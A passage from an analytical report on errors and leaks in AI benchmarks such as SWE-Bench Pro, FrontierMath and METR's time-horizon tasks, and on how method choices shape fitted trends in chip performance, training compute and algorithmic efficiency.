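OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a test of longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the test). Teams of five engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

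By these counts, only 66–73% of the tasks were sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have gotten at least 8 to 14 points of its score from broken ones. This was possible partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes, a fault the engineers found more often than the agents did.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI began assembling in 2024 with funding from OpenAI. Its first version grew to 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A program checks each answer, so a mistake in the problem statement, the answer key or the program can make a correct answer count as wrong.

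When FrontierMath launched in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of its problems had errors. By October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). An earlier LessWrong post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, noted that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated, and the problem's author agreed. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems, as recorded in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For one of them, the grader had rejected correct answers from several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

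The full extent came out when Epoch AI used AI models to help review the problems. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After checks by people, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave the share with errors as 42%. That is six times the launch estimate, and the first version had been in use for about 19 months. The change log on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the repairs:

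| | Old total | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Epoch AI reports that all scores rose while rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Secondary sources give GPT-5.5's Tier 4 scores before and after the revision. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts them at 35.4% and 72.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the later score at about 75%. The corrections cannot explain the whole rise. The old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI removed seven of these 48 and corrected at most 12. Even if GPT-5.5 kept its 17 and gained all 12, it would have solved 29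 of the remaining 41, or 71%. Luck or a change in settings must account for the rest. Luck matters in a test this small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

The errors also undermine Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate that about 20% of the problems were out of reach for the models it had tested. Epoch AI had pooled all its runs and found that models had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. It estimated that repeated runs of the same models would never solve more than 70%, and it allowed 10% for errors, which left the 20%. The true share of faulty problems in these tiers is 43%, the same as the share that no model had solved. The match may be partly a coincidence, since a model can still get credit on a faulty problem, but errors probably explain much of the apparent difficulty.

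OpenAI's access to the questions raised a separate concern about leaks. It owns 300 of them and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. In Tier 4 it can see 28 of the 48 private problems. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved across its two runs were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. Eight problems are too few to rule out an advantage, but the results show no sign of one.

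### When rankings survive

Errors in an answer key tend not to change model rankings, because every model loses marks on the same questions. This was true of ImageNet and largely true of FrontierMath. A faulty benchmark can therefore be fairly reliable for comparing two models even when it gives a badly wrong estimate of what either can do. Forecasters who extend a trend in scores need accurate estimates of ability, not just accurate rankings.

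Reusing a test set for years does not necessarily spoil its ranking of models either. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new ImageNet photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11–14 percentage points lower on the new set, but each point gained on the old test went with more than a point gained on the new one. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have gained least on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

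Leaked questions are more likely than wrong answer keys to change how models rank, because they help only the models that trained on the leaked text. Phi and Mistral models scored several points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models lost almost nothing, so a smaller model that seemed close to the leaders on GSM8K was actually further behind.

### What auditors can miss

An error rate depends on which questions the auditors choose. OpenAI's 59.4% applies to problems that o3 had trouble with, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. An audit of failures also cannot find tests that are too easy to pass, which is probably why lax tests were among the main faults found in SWE-Bench Pro but not in SWE-bench Verified. Northcutt and colleagues could find only errors that their algorithm flagged.

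The number of errors an audit finds also depends on who does the checking. Engineers and AI agents who checked the same 286 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro disagreed about 49 of them on balance. Some of FrontierMath's errors may have been too subtle for the first reviewers, and OpenAI notes that better models now make it practical to inspect tasks much more deeply. Later audits may therefore find more errors even in benchmarks whose quality has not changed.

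The main obstacle to finding leaks is access to the training text. Llemma's developers could count the GSM8K problems in their data, but nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can do the same for those companies' models. Angulo and colleagues propose that developers publish a short record with each score, listing the checks they made and how many attempts the model had, and writing "unknown" where they cannot tell. Of the 41 documents they examined, only 13% reported how much effort had gone into getting the model to perform its best, and none covered all five ways answers can reach a model. These figures are rough because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed. Their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

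## Fitted trends in hardware and computing power

Because chips keep getting faster and cheaper, researchers describe them with a rate of change, usually a doubling time. Estimates of how long computing speed per dollar takes to double have ranged from about 1.5 to 5 years, although many cover overlapping periods.

### How the choices behind a line change its slope

To fit such a trend, a researcher lists chips with their release dates, speeds and prices, divides speed by price, and fits a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of the result against the date. The slope is in orders of magnitude per year. Dividing 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) by the slope gives the doubling time in years. In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a line to data on 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most developers train models) and got a slope of 0.122, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

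*2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, used both launch prices and later shop prices. At launch prices, the cost of a given speed in 32-bit arithmetic fell at a rate of tenfold in about 12.5 years. At the prices in 38,138 online listings for 352 GPUs, the rate was tenfold in 17 years. The launch data start in 2007 and the listings in 2011, but this explains only part of the gap, since launch prices from 2011 onwards give 13.5 years. Much of the rest probably comes from older chips, which get cheaper after launch. In early 2011 the best shop price was already below the best launch price, so shop prices had less far to fall.

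The number format can affect a fitted trend more than the price does. Chips can store each number in 32 bits, 16 or fewer, and they calculate faster with shorter numbers. Neural networks tolerate the lost precision, so Nvidia added 16-bit circuits to its chips in 2016 and, a year later, tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. AI Impacts estimated that a tenfold fall in cost takes 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and about 5 for the 16-bit operations that tensor cores perform. It suspected that the faster rates partly reflected a catching-up period, as designers gave 16-bit circuits more of the chip.

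Later data support that suspicion. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that tensor cores made an average chip about eight times as fast in 16-bit as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Speed in 32-bit was doubling every 2.3 years, so switching to 16-bit on tensor cores gave a speedup equal to about seven years of progress. Developers can make such a switch only a few times, and they have already moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

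Fitted trends also depend on which chips are included. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for all 470 GPUs, every 2.07 years for the 26 that machine learning researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for those with the best performance per dollar in each month. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that broad samples give too much weight to chips that few developers use. They studied only Nvidia's data-centre chips and found that speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. Some earlier studies had put the yearly growth in 16-bit speed 26 to 37 percentage points lower.

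Finally, the estimated doubling time depends on which years are measured, because chips improve in steps. Epoch AI estimated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, and then roughly doubled each year as the newer Blackwell chips took over. The doubling time is 12 years using data up to mid-2024 and 1.7 years using all three years.

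### Successive estimates of performance per dollar

The table converts all the estimates to doubling times.

| Source | Chips and years | Number format | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest in shops, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest in shops, 2015–2020 | 16-bit | 3.0 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest in shops, 2015–2020 | 16-bit, tensor cores | 1.5 years |
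| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine learning chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All major AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for bit length | 1.7 years |

The estimated doubling time for GPU performance per dollar fell from 5.1 to 2.5 years mostly because the method changed. The two estimates cover heavily overlapping periods and use the same number format, but AI Impacts tracked the cheapest chips on sale, while Epoch AI fitted a line through every model at its recorded price. Epoch AI also distrusted AI Impacts' estimate of a fast trend for tensor cores because it rested on nine data points.

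The 2.1-year figure from 2023 barely differed from the 2.07 years that Epoch AI found for machine learning chips in 2022. Epoch AI had nevertheless preferred 2.5 years as a measure of hardware progress, because it thought that laboratories had begun spending more to get the best chips, which would make the chips in the sample improve faster than chips in general.

The revision to 1.7 years reflects several changes in method. Epoch AI now multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doesn't count as progress by itself. It weights each chip by what buyers spent on it, and includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The estimate also covers a much shorter period. The new 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years overlaps the 2023 interval of 1.6 to 2.9, so the two estimates don't show that progress sped up.

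Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures also suggest a rate between the old and new ones. They found that launch prices doubled about every five years, or 0.20 times a year, while speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled 0.70 times a year. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about 0.50 times a year, or once every two years. The same calculation for 32-bit speed gives 2.5 years. Both results are approximate because the price and speed data may not cover exactly the same chips.

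The older figures are still in use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, gives the 1.7-year doubling time, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated 13 days later, still gives 2.5 years. Over a decade, performance per dollar grows 59-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second. The second page also reports that the H100 of 2022 did 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which would mean a doubling every 1.5 years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit arithmetic so that old and new chips are comparable, but this leaves out much of the improvement in recent chips.

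### Energy efficiency

Energy efficiency is speed divided by power, and researchers usually take the power from the manufacturer's rating. A 2019 study of more than 4,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI cited in 2022, found that efficiency doubled every three to four years. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 3.0 years for machine learning chips and 2.7 years for GPUs in general, both in 32-bit arithmetic. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman (2024) reported a rate for the leading chips that implies a doubling every 2.1 years.

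The faster figures are probably due mainly to the choice of chips and number format. The 2023 estimate left out the tensor cores that account for much of a modern chip's speed. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, power doubled only every 15 years, which implies that efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.9 years in 32-bit, again assuming comparable sets of chips.

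Epoch AI's November 2026 overview combines two of these estimates, a 40% yearly gain in efficiency and a doubling time of 2.7 years. They are inconsistent, because a 40% yearly gain doubles efficiency every 2.1 years, while doubling every 2.7 years is a yearly gain of 29%. The 2.7 figure matches the 2023 result for general GPUs and was probably carried over from it. After ten years, efficiency would be 29 times higher at the faster rate and 13 times higher at the slower one. In the overview's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, which lies between the two estimates.

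### Growth in training compute

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year. The correction came 45 months later, in February 2022, when *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Sevilla and colleagues, put the doubling time since 2010 at about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's latest figure for frontier language models is fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

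OpenAI's figure described a real burst of growth that could not last. Its trend line ran through a small number of record-setting systems, from AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two consumer GPUs in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself, which takes far more computation than learning from a fixed set of examples. In between, developers had learned to spread training over many chips, and companies had begun to pay for it. Moving from two chips to hundreds gives very rapid growth, but developers can do it only once. After that, compute grows only as fast as budgets, chips and the length of training runs allow. The systems at the two ends of the line also had the most influence on its slope, as the end points do in a scaling-law fit.

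Later models can be used to test the 3.4-month doubling time. Training GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 6ND formula. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released 62 months later. Compute therefore rose about 1,600-fold, doubling every 5.8 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have raised it about 300,000-fold, to nearly 10²⁹ FLOPs, which is about 190 times Epoch AI's estimate.

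The 2019 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, repeated the 3.4-month figure. It described compute as having doubled at that rate since 2012 but gave no end date, which made a rate from one past period look current.

The more recent revision of the doubling time, from six months to 5.2, may not mean that training compute is growing faster. Sevilla and colleagues studied more than a hundred notable systems of every kind, while the 2026 figure covers only leading language models. Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year includes the older rate. Many recent data points are estimates by outsiders, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOPs could lower some of them. None of these rates includes gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance.

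### Total AI computing power

To add up different chips in a common unit, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip with 2.3 times the H100's peak counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. It mainly uses Nvidia's revenue and chip prices to work out how many chips the company sold.

An early estimate covered Nvidia alone and put the growth in total computing power at 2.3-fold a year since 2019. In January 2026 Epoch AI included other chip designers and found 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months. The headline described total capacity, but the trend was fitted to quarterly sales. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. The last two estimates differ mainly in the period they cover, since the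 January one includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Anyone can reproduce this effect with a small data set. Adding up the January 2026 estimates for each quarter gives these totals, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 117 | 925 | 2,718 |
| April–June | 245 | 1,119 | 3,047 |
| July–September | 394 | 1,361 | 3,892 |
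| October–December | 534 | 1,903 | incomplete |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four 2023 totals gives 7.5-fold growth a year and a doubling time of 4.1 months. The seven totals from 2024 and 2025 give 2.7-fold growth and 8.3 months. All eleven together give 3.8-fold growth and 6.3 months, a rate that describes neither period well. Estimates for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in early 2024, when they make up a quarter of the total. The resulting jump affects the fit to all eleven totals but not the two shorter fits, because the data are split at that point.

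The choice of window would have greatly affected a forecast. Extending the 2023 line to the third quarter of 2025 predicts sales of 20 million H100-equivalents, but the actual total was 3.9 million, even with the three extra companies included.

### Why the growth rates can all be right

Several other figures seem to conflict with the nine-month doubling because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

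| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6× | 4.6 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| All chips sold to date, in 8-bit operations | year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| All chips sold to date, for running agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5.5 months |
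| Largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute of frontier training runs | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from quarterly sales. According to the January estimates, sales in the third quarter of 2025 were 2.9 times those of a year earlier, while the total sold since 2022 had grown 3.3-fold. Few chips were sold before the 2023 rush, so the stock was still small and each new quarter added a large share to it. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that rate.

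The 4.6-fold figure is in a different unit. A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how well it runs agents, because the chip is often idle until data arrives from its memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index, published on 9 November 2026, that includes memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Newer chips score much better on it. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives the change per operation: the average operation in the world's stock of AI chips became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

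Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. A constant installation delay lowers the number running at any date without changing the long-run growth rate.

Training compute can outgrow the stock of chips for a while because developers train their largest models for longer and on a bigger share of the chips. If training compute grew 5-fold a year and the computing power of the chip stock grew 2.6-fold, the largest training run's share of the world's computing power would almost double every year. That can't go on indefinitely, so either the chip supply must grow faster or training compute must grow more slowly.

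### Margins of error and changes in the mix

A fitted line can establish the average growth rate of a defined quantity over a defined period. With enough data, it can also detect a large change in that rate. The slowdown in chip sales growth after 2023 is clear even in eleven quarterly totals, but smaller changes are harder to confirm. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may be only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

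The published margin of error usually covers only the scatter of the points around the fitted line. AI Impacts gave its 17-year figure a 95% interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years, but its estimate from launch prices was 12.5 years. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that a doubling time under two years was implausible given its data, but its current estimate is 1.7 years. Both ranges may have been calculated correctly, but neither allowed for a different choice of chips, prices or formats.

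A fitted trend also doesn't show what caused it. In Epoch AI's latest series, Google's and Amazon's chips appear to offer far more performance per dollar than Nvidia's, partly because Epoch AI prices them near what the companies pay to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. If Google and Amazon bought more of their own chips, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

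All of these trends also use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. In 2023, Epoch AI cited a range of roughly 20% to 70% of peak for actual training runs. In the same study, memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while speed doubled every 2.3 years. A chip that waits longer for data uses less of its peak speed, so the speed developers actually get may grow more slowly than the fitted line.

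## Fitted trends in algorithms and task length

Developers also save compute by improving their methods. Researchers measure the saving by fixing a level of performance and working out how much less compute later models need to reach it. They usually report a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. Published estimates have dropped from 16 months in 2020 to under five in 2025. Other trends are in what finished models can do. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which estimates how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. Its estimated doubling time has fallen from seven months to three.

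### The same result with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on images. By 2019 it had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Later studies replaced this direct comparison with statistical models that try to separate gains due to better methods from those due to more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, estimated a halving time of nine months for image classifiers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others, used data on hundreds of language models and estimated a halving time of eight months and a 22,000-fold total saving between 2012 and 2023. Most recently, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold saving in compute each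 year.

| Study | What stays fixed | Saving per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on images | 2.5× | 9 months |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 months |

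The table does not show that progress has sped up. Each row measures progress differently, and the range around the 2025 estimate, from no saving to a 50-fold saving a year, includes all the earlier estimates.

### Why the sixfold figure is so uncertain

The 2025 estimate starts from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models that never took the same test. The method gives each model one number for capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

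score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Models trained with the same recipe should share the same b, so the slope of capability against compute within each family gives k. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for three families, all from Meta, and the average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year.

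Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimated saving a great deal. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold saving, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold saving. When k is lower, compute seems to help less, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues suspect the Llama 3.1 result but found no reason to exclude it. Meta also trained models of very different sizes on nearly the same amount of text, so k mostly measures the return on a larger model rather than on a balanced increase in model size and data.

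### Which inventions saved the compute

If methods improved 22,000-fold, the savings from individual inventions should multiply to that figure. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such inventions by changing one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model tracks word order, and measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of two.

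The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual gains would give a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the usual design for language models before the transformer, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers brings the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the two lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical amount of compute in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage, even for a transformer sized by the 2020 rule. Switching to the 2022 rule multiplies this by 3.7, and the remaining inventions multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

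That is within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues compare yearly rates of 2.1-fold and 2.83-fold, but the rates are closer than that, because the 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the remaining gap may come from the method used in 2024. Compute and algorithms improved together, so a statistical model can easily attribute gains from one to the other. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the 2024 total by about a factor of ten.

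The reconstruction is also uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it takes about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the fitted lines extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The LSTM's slope could be too shallow as well, since nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as carefully as transformers.

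The small-scale result is firmer, and it implies that better methods have helped small developers much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the gain over ten years may be only 20-fold. Moore's law, the doubling of a chip's transistors about every two years, would give a 32-fold gain over the same period. The small-scale result also implies that a halt in compute growth could slow the improvement in methods. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as an open possibility when considering whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more compute.

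### Catching up with old results and advancing the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the choice of baseline can determine whether measured progress is positive or zero. If developers build ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, their efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens as compute rises. But they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Both calculations are correct, but a forecaster who applied the 63% rate to today's models would expect efficiency gains that may never occur.

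Fixing a level of performance has a similar effect. It measures how cheaply later developers can repeat a known result, which is easier than getting a new one. They know the result is possible, often know roughly how to get it, and can use distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. The cost of matching a two-year-old model can therefore fall very fast while the best models improve more slowly.

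Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because a distilled model's own training compute does not include the compute used to train its teacher. Their sixfold figure covers models that set capability records. When they instead followed the models with the best methods at each date, regardless of size, the figure rose to about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

All these estimates cover only training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. But part of that apparent saving is compute moved from training to use.

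### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks have no usable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

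METR then runs a model about six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) stresses that the horizon measures how much human labour the model can replace half the time, not how long the model can work unaided. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

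In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR already suspected a faster pace for recent models, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the trend as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

### New models or new tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also moved its tests to different software. It published doubling times for both the old and new sets of tasks, so readers can separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of looking only at newer models.

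| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The new tasks did not change the long trend, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time on that trend is 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, though six and a half would be closer. Leaving out data from before 2024 cuts the doubling time to 109 days on the old tasks, and the new tasks cut it further, to 89. On a logarithmic scale, restricting the data to recent models accounts for about three-quarters of the drop from 196 to 89 days, and the revised test accounts for the rest. The split is approximate because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

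The new tasks steepened the trend line by lowering its early end and raising its late end. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times the older model's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. Over the 21 months between their releases, that shortens the doubling time from 5.2 months to 3.6, though neither model changed. The estimates for these two models moved the most, so the effect on the whole trend is smaller. METR says that the new doubling time since 2023 means 20% faster progress, but a doubling time 20% shorter means growth about 25% faster.

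METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Most of the changes in the estimates are within the old margins of error, but those margins assume an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlap heavily.

Some of the speed-up in 2024 may also come from using human time to measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons crossed that range between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about 60 minutes). Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

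### Running out of hard tasks

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, which has been difficult for some time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks. The January revision raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. But people had completed timed runs on only 5 of those 31 tasks, so the task lengths at the top of the scale are mostly estimates.

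METR's February 2026 progress report described the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Because models failed few of the tasks, the result depended more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted constants from growing too large. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less, so the January doubling times were slightly too short. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

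On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays an account from the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That matches the 109 days that METR had measured since 2024 on its original tasks. No model met the standard on work that requires judgement.

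### The capabilities index and its 2024 speed-up

The method behind Epoch AI's index also points to faster progress from 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted the record-setting models with a line that could change slope once. The slope changed in April 2024, rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. Epoch AI puts the speed-up at about 90%. METR's data suggested that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, which would be a 1.75-fold increase in pace.

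The statistical evidence for the bend is weaker than this agreement suggests. When Ho and colleagues ran the same procedure on simulated data with no speed-up, it detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average. The increase in the real data also fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detection. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, since every model that set a record after October 2024 was one, but the fitted bend came some months before the first of these models.

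The index and METR's chart could also agree because they share faults. Both use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to score. The index leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, which could exaggerate the 2024 speed-up. Scores also depend on the prompt and on how much compute a model may use to answer, and any wrong answer keys or leaked questions in the benchmarks affect the index too. The weighting is also arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence on the index.

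These faults matter more now that the index is used to support larger claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities, as measured on Epoch AI's index, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate against anything else.

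### Steady slopes, uncertain levels

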